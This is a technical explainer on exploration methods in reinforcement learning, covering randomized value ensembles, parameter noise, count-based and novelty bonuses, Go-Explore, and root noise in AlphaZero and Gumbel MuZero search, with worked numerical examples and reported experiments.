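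Later work dealt with the averaging. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) cites worst-case bounds by Daniel Russo from 2019, an improvement by Priyank Agrawal and co-workers from 2021, and a near-optimal method by Zhihan Xiong and co-workers from 2022. The 2022 method is again for agents with a separate value for every situation and action.

For the boat, the bound suggests that the number of episodes needed grows as the fifth power of the number of rows. Ignoring constants, that is 3.2 million episodes for 20 rows, more than coin-flipping needs. The guarantee helps only on longer chains. For 50 rows, it gives about 300 million episodes, compared with a quadrillion for coin-flipping.

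### Experiments on the chain and the cart-pole

In experiments by Osband and colleagues, learning times for an agent with separate values grew roughly as the fifth power too. With 10 rows, the agent had lower regret than UCRL2, an optimistic method, but higher regret than PSRL, which draws a complete model of the task from its beliefs before each episode. UCRL2 and PSRL both model every situation, which is impractical in large tasks.

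The researchers then had the agent estimate values from a small number of shared features, so that experience in one cell also changed its values for others. Learning time now grew only about as fast as the square of the number of rows, and the agent learned the 50-row problem within a few thousand episodes. They had built the features so that the agent could represent the correct values. When they added errors to the features, the method still worked with moderate errors but failed with large ones, especially when there were few features.

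The size of the noise, set by v, also mattered. When the researchers added random variation to the rewards themselves, agents with too small a v sometimes gave up too early and never opened the chest. Agents with too large a v still learned, but more slowly. A resampling agent adds no noise and instead fits its values to a random selection of its records, in which some appear several times and others not at all. Resampling worked about as well as the best v, and nobody had to choose a v.

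The cart-pole experiment used a task with continuous motion. A pole hangs from a cart on a rail, and the agent has to swing it upright by pushing the cart left or right during an episode of about a thousand time steps. Each push reduces the reward by 0.01, and the agent earns a reward of 1 per time step only while the pole is nearly upright and steady and the cart is near the middle. Any short burst of random pushes therefore loses reward, and the agent discovers the positive reward only after a long series of well-timed pushes.

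A standard deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates action values, explored by epsilon-greedy choice. It learned to keep still and collect a reward of 0, however slowly the researchers reduced ε from 1 to 0. An agent that used randomized values, with 20 networks of the same design, learned to swing the pole up. The randomized method also failed with simpler networks, so it needed both lasting exploration and a network able to represent the solution. The two agents also differed in size, since the randomized agent trained 20 networks instead of one.

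### Ensembles, noisy weights and correlated actions

Refitting a large network to all past data before every episode would take far too long. The group of 20 networks, or ensemble, avoids this. Each network trains continuously on its own altered version of the data, and the agent picks one at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. On a 25-row version of the boat problem, Osband and colleagues found little benefit from using more than about 20 networks.

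Ian Osband and other co-workers had introduced this idea in 2016 as Bootstrapped DQN, in which the networks differed only in their resampled data and random initial weights. Vashishtha (2026), in *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution*, explains the weakness of that version. If all the records show a reward of zero, every resampled set does too, and the networks all come to predict zero. In 2018, Osband and co-workers therefore added a second network with fixed random weights to each member of the ensemble. Training cancels out the second network's effect where the agent has data, but elsewhere the members' predictions continue to differ. The second network serves the same purpose as the random starting values in step 2.

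Another approach uses one network and adds noise to its weights. Groups led by Matthias Plappert and Meire Fortunato each published a version in 2018. *Learning to Explore with Parameter-Space Noise* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the altered network as a distinct agent that follows a consistent strategy for the whole episode. Whether the noise also follows uncertainty depends on how the method sets the amount of noise. Equal noise on every weight can change the agent's behaviour even in situations it knows well.

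A simpler technique, used in robot control, makes the noise on each action similar to the noise on the last one. For example, the agent might keep 90% of the previous noise and add a small new draw, so that the noise pushes in roughly the same direction for about ten steps. This helps to move a heavy robot arm, on which independent pushes would largely cancel out. DDPG, a 2015 algorithm for continuous control, used this kind of noise to explore. But the noise lasts only for a fixed time and doesn't depend on what the agent already knows.

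### Evidence from 2026

These methods have not replaced dithering. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) reports that practical deep reinforcement learning still relies largely on independent noise at each step.

Lasting noise still has an advantage on the boat problem when neural networks do the learning. Vashishtha ran several methods ten times each on the 20-row version, for 10,000 episodes. The standard DQN never found the treasure. An ensemble of 20 networks with fixed random partners learned the best policy after about 5,200 episodes on average, and a new method with a single network needed about 600. The new method mixes invented records, with random rewards between 0 and 1, into the training data and then keeps the network unchanged for an episode. It failed in all ten runs without the invented records, as one would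 expect from Vashishtha's explanation of Bootstrapped DQN.

The 600 episodes are impressive for one network, but the invented rewards suit this problem unusually well. They average 0.5, while almost every real reward is zero or slightly negative, so unexplored cells look very attractive.

Diaz-Bone and colleagues found much less benefit from ensembles. They removed the rewards and measured how much of each environment an agent visited. Their ensemble, in which the agent followed one randomly chosen member per episode, did well in a spiral maze. It added little to ordinary action noise on a 50-row version of the boat problem or with a simulated running robot. The 50-row test lasted only 10,000 episodes, which may be too few for an ensemble. If an ensemble's learning time grows as the cube of the number of rows, as Vashishtha reports, then the 5,200 episodes needed for 20 rows would grow to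 about 80,000 for 50. But other exploration methods did make progress within 10,000 episodes.

They trace such failures to the neural networks. In their tests, ensembles gave overconfident estimates for situations far from their data. The fixed random networks also interfered with learning ordinary values, and networks gradually lost their ability to adapt as the unexplored region moved. Their method, DEVOTE, corrects these faults and matched or beat the alternatives in every environment they tried. DEVOTE still passes uncertainty back from later steps to earlier ones, but it turns that uncertainty into a bonus instead of drawing one random set of values. This suggests that looking many steps ahead matters more than the random draw.

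Ensembles have also worked with a nine-billion-parameter language model. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used an ensemble in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. They attached 100 small networks, each with a fixed random partner, to the part of the system that predicts those choices, increasing that part's size by less than 5%. The language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the system requested a judgement on the pair about which the small networks disagreed most.

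With fewer than 20,000 judgements, this method matched standard training with 200,000. Part of this tenfold reduction came from updating the model as judgements came in, whereas the standard method collected all its answers from the original model. Updating without the ensemble also did much better than the standard method. Another language model supplied the judgements in place of people. The claimed thousandfold reduction at a million judgements is an extrapolation. The experiment supports using ensembles to measure uncertainty at scale, but the system chose the pair with the most disagreement and did not follow one random draw through a whole task.

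Bai and colleagues trained language models with seven billion parameters on mathematics problems, using a program to check the answers. Language models normally explore by choosing each word partly at random, and small independent deviations can add up and derail a long argument. Bai and colleagues instead added noise to the model's weights and kept it fixed while the model wrote a complete answer. They report that the trained model was more likely to solve a problem at least once when given many attempts (up to 256). Their noise lasts for a whole answer, but it has the same size for every weight, so it doesn't follow what the model is uncertain about.

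*Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) combines the two improvements. Its method draws the model's weights from an approximate Bayesian belief, which it can update during training, so the model learns how much noise to add. This can improve results and speed up training without more sampled answers.

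## Bonuses for novelty

An agent can also explore without randomness by adding a novelty bonus to the score of each plan it has rarely tried. The bonus shrinks as the agent gains experience with the plan. The agent therefore retries a neglected plan after a predictable wait, rather than whenever a random draw happens to favour it.

### The upper-confidence bonus

The bonus should be large enough that a plan's estimated reward plus its bonus is almost certainly at least its true average reward. The agent then gives up on a plan only when even a generous estimate of its reward ranks it below another plan.

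Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, turns this into a formula. Suppose an agent has tried a plan N times and its rewards lie between 0 and 1. The chance that the average of those rewards falls short of the true average by more than u is at most exp(−2Nu²). Setting this chance equal to a small number p and solving for u gives

u = √(ln(1/p) / 2N)

The agent makes many choices, so p has to shrink over time or the mistakes will add up. The usual version, UCB1 (for "upper confidence bound"), sets p to 1/t⁴ after t choices. The total for plan i is then

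total = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / Nᵢ)

The bonus falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of tries, like the noise in Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration. It also rises slowly with t, so if the agent ignores a plan, that plan's bonus keeps growing until the agent tries it again.

The table tracks an agent that has tried plans A and B once each. A gave its usual reward of 0.5, and B failed. B fails again the next time the agent tries it.

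| Choices made so far | Total for A | Total for B | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.68 | 1.18 | A |
| 3 | 1.55 | 1.48 | A |
| 4 | 1.46 | 1.67 | B (fails) |
| 5 | 1.54 | 1.27 | A |
| 6 | 1.45 | 1.34 | A |
| 7 | 1.38 | 1.40 | B |

A greedy agent would never have gone back to B, and an agent with Gumbel noise of scale 0.1 would have waited 150 choices on average.

The same formula limits the regret from exploration. As long as B's total is at least its true average of 0.6, the agent takes A only when A's total is also at least 0.6. A's score is exactly 0.5, so its bonus must be at least 0.1, which is possible only while the agent has tried A at most 200 ln t times. Over a million choices, this limits A to about 2,760 tries and the regret to about 276, compared with about 67,000 for greedy choice. B's total can also fall below 0.6, but p falls so fast that this happens on fewer than one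 choice on average, however long the agent runs.

The advantage over greedy choice is smaller over a thousand choices. The agent still takes A roughly 250 times because it can't yet be sure that B is better. It loses about 25 in reward, compared with 67 for greedy choice.

### Counting visits to situations

In a task with many steps, the agent can count how often it has taken each action in each situation. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, describe a 2008 method by Strehl and Littman that gives each situation x the value

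V(x) = highest over actions a of [ R(x,a) + γ × expected V(next situation) + β/√N(x,a) ]

Here R(x,a) is the average reward so far for action a in situation x, N(x,a) is the number of times the agent has taken that action there, and β sets the size of the bonus. The discount factor γ, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The value of the next situation includes the bonuses available there, so a bonus at the end of a long route raises the score of every step towards it. In the boat problem, a large enough bonus for the unopened chest produces deep exploration without a random draw.

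The square root matters because no bonus of at most β/N can guarantee near-optimal behaviour, whatever the value of β, as Kolter and Ng proved in 2009. After 100 tries of plan B, the typical error in its average is about 0.05. With β at 1, a square-root bonus is 0.1, which is larger than that error, while a bonus of 1/N is only 0.01. With the smaller bonus, the agent can abandon a good plan while its average is still too low. Bellemare and colleagues show that a bonus equal to the information an agent immediately gains from an observation has the same fault, because that gain also shrinks at least as fast as 1/N.

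### Pseudo-counts

Counting fails when situations almost never repeat exactly. In a video game, one moving enemy is enough to make the screen new, so nearly every count is zero. Bellemare and colleagues address this with a density model, a program that learns from the screens so far and assigns a probability to any screen. They estimate a screen's count from how much its probability rises after the model trains on that screen once more.

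Let ρ be the probability the model gives to a screen, and ρ′ the probability it would give after training on that screen once more. If the model kept ordinary counts, with N̂ sightings of this screen among n̂ in total, then

ρ = N̂/n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1)

Solving the two equations for the unknown N̂ gives the pseudo-count:

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

For a screen that made up 2 of the last 100, ρ is 0.02, ρ′ is 3/101, and the formula gives exactly 2. The formula also works for a screen the agent has never seen. If the model gives the new screen a probability of 0.001 because of similar screens, and seeing it once raises that to 0.0015, the pseudo-count is again about 2, as if the agent had already seen the screen twice.

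In the Atari experiments, the bonus was 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), where N̂ is the screen's pseudo-count. This gives 0.5 for a completely new screen, about 0.05 for a pseudo-count of 1, and about 0.005 for a pseudo-count of 100.

One test of the pseudo-counts used Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The chicken waited at the bottom for 250,000 frames, walked upwards for the next 250,000, and then repeated both phases. The pseudo-count for reaching the top was almost zero at the first crossing and then grew in line with the real number of crossings. It correctly stayed below the pseudo-count for the starting position, since the chicken had been at the start about 140,000 times and at the top 1,285 times. But both pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the real counts, and the ratio between them did not match the real ratio.

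Seeing a screen must never lower the probability the density model assigns to it, or the formula gives a negative count. The model must also learn more and more slowly, as *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) points out in adapting the method to a neural network. If the model keeps learning fast, its probability for a familiar screen still shifts noticeably, and the formula gives that screen a low count, as if it were new.

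### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, dispensed with the density model. Their method uses two neural networks. The target network f starts with random weights and never changes, so it turns each screen x into a fixed but arbitrary list of numbers. The predictor network g trains on the screens the agent meets and learns to produce the same list. The bonus is the predictor's squared error:

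bonus(x) = ‖g(x) − f(x)‖²

The target's arbitrary numbers are useful because the predictor can learn them only from examples, so its error is low on screens like those it has trained on and high on others. Burda and colleagues tested this with images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on many zeros and a varying number of images of another digit, and its error on new images of that digit fell as the number of examples rose. In principle, a predictor could learn to copy the target perfectly on every possible input, which would eliminate the bonus everywhere, but ordinary training did not produce a perfect copy in the digit test.

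The agent also treats the end of a game differently for bonuses and for points. A player who dies trying a tricky jump towards a suspected secret room can try again, but has to replay the start. If an agent's future bonuses dropped to zero at each death, it would be too cautious, so Burda and colleagues let the bonuses continue into the next game. They couldn't do the same with points, because an agent could then collect an early reward, die on purpose and repeat. The agent therefore learns one value for future points and another for future bonuses, and uses their sum.

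### Bonuses in the score and bonuses in the reward

UCB1 adds its bonus only at the moment of choice. The stored averages contain nothing but real rewards, so if the designer removes the bonus, the agent immediately chooses by its honest estimates. Pseudo-counts and random network distillation normally work differently. They add the bonus to the reward on which the agent trains, so that

training reward = task reward + bonus

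The agent then learns to pursue the bonus as well as the task. Suppose plan C gives a reward of 0.3, and early bonuses have raised its learned score to 0.8, above A's 0.5. Once the bonus reaches zero, an agent with a learning rate of 0.1 still chooses C nine more times before C's score drops below A's. If the agent had instead added the bonus only when choosing a plan, it would have stopped choosing C as soon as the bonus fell below 0.2.

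In a neural network the effect can last longer. Many agents have no separate score from which the bonus could be removed, because training adjusts the policy itself, making actions more likely if they led to a high sum of reward and bonus. Burda and colleagues noticed that once their agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects, though it had no points to gain from this. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, slipped between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. They suggest that such moments stayed novel because they are hard to reach and survive, so the agent had little experience of them.

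### Novel situations and uncertain values

In a bandit problem, the only thing to learn about a plan is its average reward, so a bonus for rarely tried plans is also a bonus for uncertain ones. In larger tasks, novelty and uncertainty about reward can differ. A delivery robot that turns into an unfamiliar dead end earns a novelty bonus even if it already knows that no one there places orders. It earns almost no bonus at a depot it passes every day, even if it has never checked whether there are parcels to collect. The Atari bonus depends only on the screen, so an untried action on a familiar screen earns no extra bonus.

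Osband and colleagues, who developed the randomized action values of the previous section, object to count bonuses partly because of this gap. A density model's measure of similarity between situations isn't learned from the task, so it may have nothing to do with reward. Two screens that differ by one small key are almost the same under a model of pixels, but their values may be very different.

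Their other complaint is that the bonuses are "uncoupled across states", meaning the method treats the uncertainty in each situation separately. Suppose a route has 100 steps, and the agent's estimate of the reward at each step has an independent typical error of 0.1. Positive and negative errors partly cancel, so the typical error of the total is only √100 × 0.1, or 1. But an agent that adds a bonus of 0.1 at every step credits the route with an extra 10, so it will go on testing the route long after the evidence has ruled it out. An agent that draws random values avoids this because its independent draws partly cancel too.

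Osband and colleagues grant that a well-designed upper-confidence method that links the uncertainties properly can match random draws, though it often requires too much computation. Pseudo-counts link situations to some extent, since a visit to one screen raises the count of similar ones. But they link only familiarity, and Bellemare and colleagues leave open where the model's measure of similarity should come from. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes one attempt to choose a better measure, a 2017 method by Martin and co-workers that computes pseudo-counts from features of the situation.

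The best practical reply is DEVOTE, a method by Diaz-Bone and colleagues that bases its bonus on uncertainty about values instead of novelty. Its good results suggest that the usual bonuses are weak because of what they measure, and that optimism itself can work well with neural networks.

### Montezuma's Revenge

For several years researchers judged novelty bonuses mainly by the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. Its first level has 24 rooms full of traps, and even a perfect player goes hundreds of steps between rewards. Agents without special exploration methods could reliably score about 2,500 points.

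With pseudo-counts, Bellemare and colleagues' agent learned to get through 15 of the 24 rooms within 50 million frames, and one run consistently scored 6,600. Across 60 Atari games, the bonus also reduced the number on which a standard agent did little or no better than random play from 15 to 10.

Burda and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that trains the policy directly. PPO alone averaged 2,497 points, and adding the random network distillation bonus raised the average to 8,152, above the human average of 4,753. One run with the bonus completed the first level and reached 17,500. Agents that received only bonuses and no points still found more than half the rooms.

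The results were mixed on the five other hard games they tried. The bonus raised the score from 0 to 1,859 on Venture and from 105 to 8,666 on Private Eye, which was still far below the human average of 69,571. It made little difference on Gravitar and Solaris, and neither agent found any positive reward on Pitfall.

Burda and colleagues also explain why their agent rarely finished the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. The level has six doors but only four keys, and each key works once. The last two doors stand one behind the other, so the player has to save two keys for them by passing up easier doors that give points immediately. The bonus for saving keys was too small and too distant to make up for the lost points. They conclude that the method handles short-term decisions, such as whether to touch an object, but not decisions that must be coordinated over a long stretch of play.

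### Attraction to unpredictable noise

An older kind of bonus equals the agent's error in predicting what it will see next. This goes wrong when the agent finds something it cannot learn to predict, such as a coin toss or a television showing static. An agent that predicts a fair coin as well as possible, giving each side a probability of one half, has a squared error of 0.25 on every toss. The bonus never fades, so the agent may keep watching. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem.

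The same problem also arises without a television. Burda and colleagues gave an agent a bonus for prediction errors in Montezuma's Revenge and set the game to repeat the agent's previous action at random, a common way to stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence. The agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary, it could not predict whether one more step would take it across, so it kept earning the bonus. It scored 400, far less than PPO with no bonus.

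One fix is to reward the agent for improving its predictions rather than for its prediction error. Predictions of static don't improve, so static soon stops earning a bonus. But measuring improvement takes a lot of computation in large tasks. Another fix, the intrinsic curiosity module, predicts only a summary of the next situation and is trained to leave random detail out of that summary.

In random network distillation, the agent predicts a target network's output for the current screen instead of predicting what comes next. That output is always the same for the same screen, and a network of the same design can in principle learn it, so a random next step creates no lasting error by itself. However, every frame of static is a new picture, and static will keep earning a bonus if the predictor is slow to learn what all such pictures have in common. Counting exact screens would be worse,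 since the count would start at zero for every frame. UCB1 avoids this problem in a bandit setting because it counts how many times each option has been tried, and that count rises however erratic the rewards are.

### Losing the way back

A novelty bonus can also run out before the agent has explored the area it leads to. Suppose an agent explores half of the left wing of a building and then, by chance, starts on the right wing. Meanwhile, its network gradually forgets the route through the left wing. Once the agent has explored all of the right wing, the known half of the left wing no longer earns a bonus, so the agent has no incentive to return to the unexplored half behind it. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) call this detachment in *First return, then explore*.

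In a related fault called derailment, an agent that keeps exploring on the way to a distant place may never arrive. If the route takes 100 steps, the agent has a 5% chance of acting at random at each step, and any random action ruins the attempt, it arrives only about 0.6% of the time.

Their method, Go-Explore, separates returning from exploring. It keeps an archive of the places it has reached and of the best sequence of actions leading to each, and repeats the following steps:

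1. It picks a place from the archive at random, with a preference for promising ones.
2. It returns there without exploring on the way. In the main Atari experiments, it did so by reloading a saved state of the game.
3. It explores from there, for example by taking random actions.
4. It adds any new places to the archive, and replaces the stored route to a known place if it has found a better one.

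Go-Explore keeps its archive small by shrinking each screen to a coarse image and treating screens with the same image as one place. A second phase trains a neural network on the best routes, adding random disturbances so that the network can cope when things don't go exactly as before.

The first version, *Go-Explore* (2019), appeared when the best bonus methods averaged about 11,500 on Montezuma's Revenge. The table compares the later version by Ecoffet and colleagues with the scores Burda and colleagues report for earlier methods.

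| Player | Average score |
|---|---|
| PPO without a bonus | 2,497 |
| Pseudo-counts | 3,700 |
| Average human | 4,753 |
| Random network distillation | 8,152 |
| Go-Explore, using only the screen | 43,791 |
| Go-Explore, told the room, position, level and keys | 1,731,645 |

The last score is above the human world record of 1.2 million. But the comparison with the other methods favors Go-Explore, because it could reload saved states while they had to play from the start every time. Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that uses a learned policy to return to earlier states.

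A simulated robot task compares Go-Explore with bonuses more directly. A robot arm earned a reward only for putting an object on a particular shelf. Go-Explore quickly found ways to reach all four shelves, two of which were behind latched doors. An agent given a count-based bonus, using the same division into places, never earned the reward, even after a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore used. It got bonuses for touching the object but never learned to grasp it reliably, which Ecoffet and colleagues attribute to derailment. Go-Explore had the advantage of reloading saved states, so the experiment doesn't show how much the archive alone contributed.

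### When the bonus outweighs the task

A bonus that fades can still add up to more than the task reward. With the Atari formula, a screen with a pseudo-count of 10,000 gives a bonus of only 0.0005. But an agent that spends 4,000 steps among such screens collects 2 in bonuses, twice a single task reward of 1. If the task reward is hard to reach, the agent may collect more reward by wandering than by pursuing the task.

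Making the bonus smaller is hard to get right because the right size differs between tasks and changes during training. Bellemare and colleagues chose their value of 0.05 after trying several. Burda and colleagues keep the bonus on a steady scale by dividing it by a running measure of how much the total bonuses vary, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give it relative to the task reward. Go-Explore avoids the problem in its second phase by training the final policy on the game's own rewards.

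In *Craftax*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested bonuses on a survival game of the same name, in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights through a dungeon. The game generates a new world for every episode, so an agent can't solve it by memorising a route. They argue that Montezuma's Revenge no longer tests exploration well, because Go-Explore could search it exhaustively only by relying on that game's fixed and mostly predictable layout.

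Matthews and colleagues trained PPO on Craftax for a billion steps, alone and with each of three bonuses: random network distillation, the intrinsic curiosity module, and E3B, which rewards an agent for moving away from what it has already seen in the current episode. None of the bonuses improved the score, and E3B significantly lowered it. They suspect that Craftax gives rewards often enough for an agent to learn without a bonus, and that adding one only distracts it. The E3B agent did explore differently, and it was the best at growing and eating a plant, a hard achievement that the strongest agent, a version of PPO with memory, ignored.

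More recent progress on the game has come largely from other improvements. In *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL*, Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) trained an agent that reached 69.66% of the maximum reward on Craftax-classic, an easier version, after only a million steps. The agent learns a model of the game, and they credit its score to a series of design choices that let it learn more from each step.

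*Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax* (Cornelisse, 2026) reports an agent that scores 162 on the full game, or 71% of the maximum, and reaches the sixth dungeon level. Cornelisse summarizes the method as PPO with an LSTM, a type of network with memory, trained from scratch for 20 billion steps. The summary lists no novelty bonus, but it is too brief to rule one out. Longer training probably doesn't fully explain the high score, because Matthews and colleagues found that their PPO agent with memory barely improved between one billion and ten billion steps.

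Cornelisse also tested an untrained network, which unlocked 14 of the game's 67 achievements at least once in 1,000 episodes of up to 10,000 steps each. It made a wooden pickaxe easily, placed a stone in about 1% of episodes, and entered the dungeon in 0.4%. An agent that plays thousands of episodes will therefore come across these rewards by chance, and some of the early achievements lead directly to others. This supports Matthews and colleagues' explanation for why bonuses didn't help. The robot arm's task had no such intermediate rewards, and PPO without a bonus earned no reward there in a billion frames.

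## Random noise inside a search over imagined plans

A planner with a model of its world can try plans in imagination, but rarely all of them. The first player in a game of Go has more than 360 possible moves, and each allows almost as many replies. The planner therefore needs a rule for choosing which plans to imagine, and this rule can get stuck just as greedy choice can. Some game-playing programs deal with this by adding random noise to the rule.

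### Tree search with two learned estimates

The best-known example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, given only the rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. For any position, the network's policy output gives each legal move a probability, and its value output predicts the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

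Before each move, the program runs many simulations, which build up a tree of imagined continuations. The current position is the root of the tree. Each simulation has three steps:

1. It starts at the root and repeatedly takes the move with the highest total (defined below), until it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet.
2. It adds this position to the tree, and the network supplies a value and a set of move probabilities for it.
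3. It passes the value back along the path, updating the average value and the visit count of every move it took.

Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, give the total for move a as

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average value of the simulations that took move a, or 0 if none did. P(a) is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of visits to the position, N(a) is the number of visits to the move, and c is a constant. The second term works like an upper-confidence bonus, except that it is very small for moves with a low network probability.

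When the simulations are finished, the program turns the visit counts into probabilities, so a move with 90 of 100 visits gets 90%. During training, it picks its move at random with these probabilities and plays on to the end of the game. It then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − [π(a₁) ln P(a₁) + π(a₂) ln P(a₂) + … ]

plus a small penalty on large network weights. Here z is the result of the game, v is the value the network predicted, and π(a) is move a's share of the visits. The first term pulls the predicted value towards the real result, and the second pulls the network's probabilities towards the visit shares. The next search then starts from better guesses.

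These guesses let AlphaZero search selectively. It examined 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, a conventional program that won none of their 100 games. But if the network gives a good move a tiny probability, the search may never visit it. Training then pushes the move's probability even lower, because its share of visits is zero.

### Dirichlet noise at the root

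To prevent this, AlphaZero alters the probabilities at the root during training. It replaces P(a) with

(1 − ε) × P(a) + ε × d(a)

The random numbers d(a) come from a Dirichlet distribution, so they are never negative and add up to 1. The distribution's setting α controls how evenly it spreads the total among them. The noise changes which plans the search examines, but not how it scores them.

The weight ε was 0.25 in AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, according to *OLIVAW* (2021), which describes an Othello program of the same type. Silver and colleagues kept AlphaGo Zero's settings unless they stated otherwise. The only setting they adjusted for each game was α, which they set to 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go, using smaller values for games with more legal moves.

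A small α concentrates the noise on a few moves. In any one draw in Go, more than half the moves each get less than a billionth of the noise, while on average about two moves get over a tenth each. *OLIVAW* explains that this pushes the search towards one particular move, whose consequences it then explores in depth. *Hyperparameter Choice as Search Bias* also describes α as a trade-off between depth and width, and cites evidence that the best balance differs from game to game.

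Suppose the network gives its favourite move a probability of 0.95 and a much better move only 0.001. The favourite has an average value of 0.2 and has received every visit so far. If c is 1, the search needs about 42,000 simulations before it visits the better move, but AlphaZero ran only 800 per move in training. If the better move happens to get a tenth of the noise, its probability rises to about 0.026, and the search visits it after about 110 simulations.

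If the value output then rates the resulting position highly, the search keeps returning to the move, and the network learns to give it a higher probability. If the rating is poor, the search moves on after using only a few simulations. *BRExIt* (2022) explains that a search with many hundreds of simulations eventually overcomes the effect of the noise, but 50 simulations are too few. Its own searches had 50, so it left the noise out.

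In a match, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits. It isn't learning from the match, so an odd move can lose the game without giving it anything to learn from. The Chessprogramming wiki reports one exception, in which AlphaZero slightly randomised its openings against opponents with a fixed set of opening moves, to avoid repeating the same game. It lost more games as a result.

### A search that does worse than its own network

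*Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) showed that a short search can make play worse. In its example, three moves have true values of 0, 0 and 1, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A program that skips the search and samples a move from these probabilities gets 0.2 on average. If the program instead has time for two simulations, each of which reveals the true value of one move, and it examines the two most likely moves and plays one of them, it gets 0. Without noise, AlphaZero's formula would examine the same two moves.

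Dirichlet noise helps only a little here. With an ε of 0.25 and an α of 1, the search reaches the third move about 23% of the time. When it does, it has usually visited two moves once each. AlphaZero chooses by visit counts, so it plays the third move only about half of those times. The average result is about 0.12, which is less than the network gets without searching.

Danihelka and colleagues also object that noise can spoil a network whose probabilities are already the best possible. They accept that AlphaZero works well with many simulations, but the problem arises when the program has few simulations compared with the number of possible moves.

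### Gumbel noise and sequential halving

Their remedy adds Gumbel noise of scale 1 to the logarithms of the network's probabilities. In the simplest version, the program has n simulations and does the following:

1. It draws a Gumbel number g(a) for every move and computes g(a) + ln P(a).
2. It keeps the n moves with the highest results and examines each of them once, which gives a value q(a).
3. It plays the candidate with the highest g(a) + ln P(a) + σ(q(a)), where σ is any function that increases with the value.

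As shown earlier for softmax choice, the highest move in step 1 is a random draw from the network's probabilities. The second highest is a random draw from the remaining moves, with their probabilities scaled up to add to 1, and so on. In the example, the chance that the two candidates include the good move is therefore

0.2 + 0.5 × (0.2/0.5) + 0.3 × (0.2/0.7) ≈ 0.49

The first term is the chance of drawing the good move first. The other two are the chances of drawing it second, after each of the other moves. Two independent draws, which could pick the same move twice, would include it only 36% of the time. If σ gives the values enough weight, the program plays the good move whenever it is a candidate, and its average result rises from 0.2 to 0.49.

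When the values are correct, the program cannot do worse on average than the network alone. To prove this for any draw of the noise, let x be the move with the highest g + ln P and y the move the program finally plays.

1. The move x is always a candidate, because it came first in step 1.
2. The program chose y over x in step 3, so g(y) + ln P(y) + σ(q(y)) is at least g(x) + ln P(x) + σ(q(x)).
3. But g(x) + ln P(x) is at least g(y) + ln P(y), because x was highest before the values came in.
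4. So σ(q(y)) must be at least σ(q(x)), which means that y is worth at least as much as x.

This holds for every draw of the noise, so it also holds on average. Because x is drawn at random from the network's probabilities, its average value equals what the network would get without searching.

The proof requires the program to use the same random numbers in steps 1 and 3. Suppose all three moves have equal values, so the search gives no reason to depart from the network's probabilities. If the program reuses the numbers, it plays the third move 20% of the time, as the network would. If it draws fresh numbers in step 3, it plays the third move 16% of the time and the first move 55% of the time instead of 50%, because it has counted the network's probabilities twice.

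Real simulations give only rough values, so the program needs to simulate promising moves more than once. Danihelka and colleagues divide the simulations by sequential halving, a bandit method from 2013. With 16 candidates and 200 simulations, the program runs four rounds of 50. Each candidate gets about three simulations in the first round, after which the program drops the half with the lowest totals. The last two candidates get 25 each in the final round.

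AlphaZero's formula derives from a bandit method that limits regret over all tries. But trying a bad move in imagination loses no reward, so only the final choice matters. Sequential halving is designed to get that choice right.

In the Go and chess experiments, σ multiplied the value, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 50 plus the visit count of the most-visited move. A lead of 0.1 in value is therefore worth at least 5 points. For any two given moves, the noise favours the worse one by more than 5 points less than 1% of the time. The noise thus has a large effect on which moves the program examines but little effect on which it plays. The method adds no noise deeper in the tree, where random choices would make the values at the root less accurate.

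Danihelka and colleagues tested the method mainly on MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game. On a small 9×9 Go board, ordinary MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, but the Gumbel version learned with two. With 400 simulations on the full-size board, the Gumbel version was at least as good as ordinary MuZero, so the method mainly saves computing time. On the small board, reducing the simulations from 200 to 16 made training steps about 11 times faster.

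The guarantee still depends on correct values. Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, changed how Gumbel AlphaZero updates its policy to allow for errors in them. Their rule takes a move's estimated advantage over the policy's average and shrinks it by the factor

τ² / (τ² + s²)

where s² is the variance of the error in the estimate and τ² is how much true advantages typically vary. If the two are equal, the rule halves the estimated advantage. The change improved results in 9×9 Go and chess.

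### Does root noise help or slow learning?

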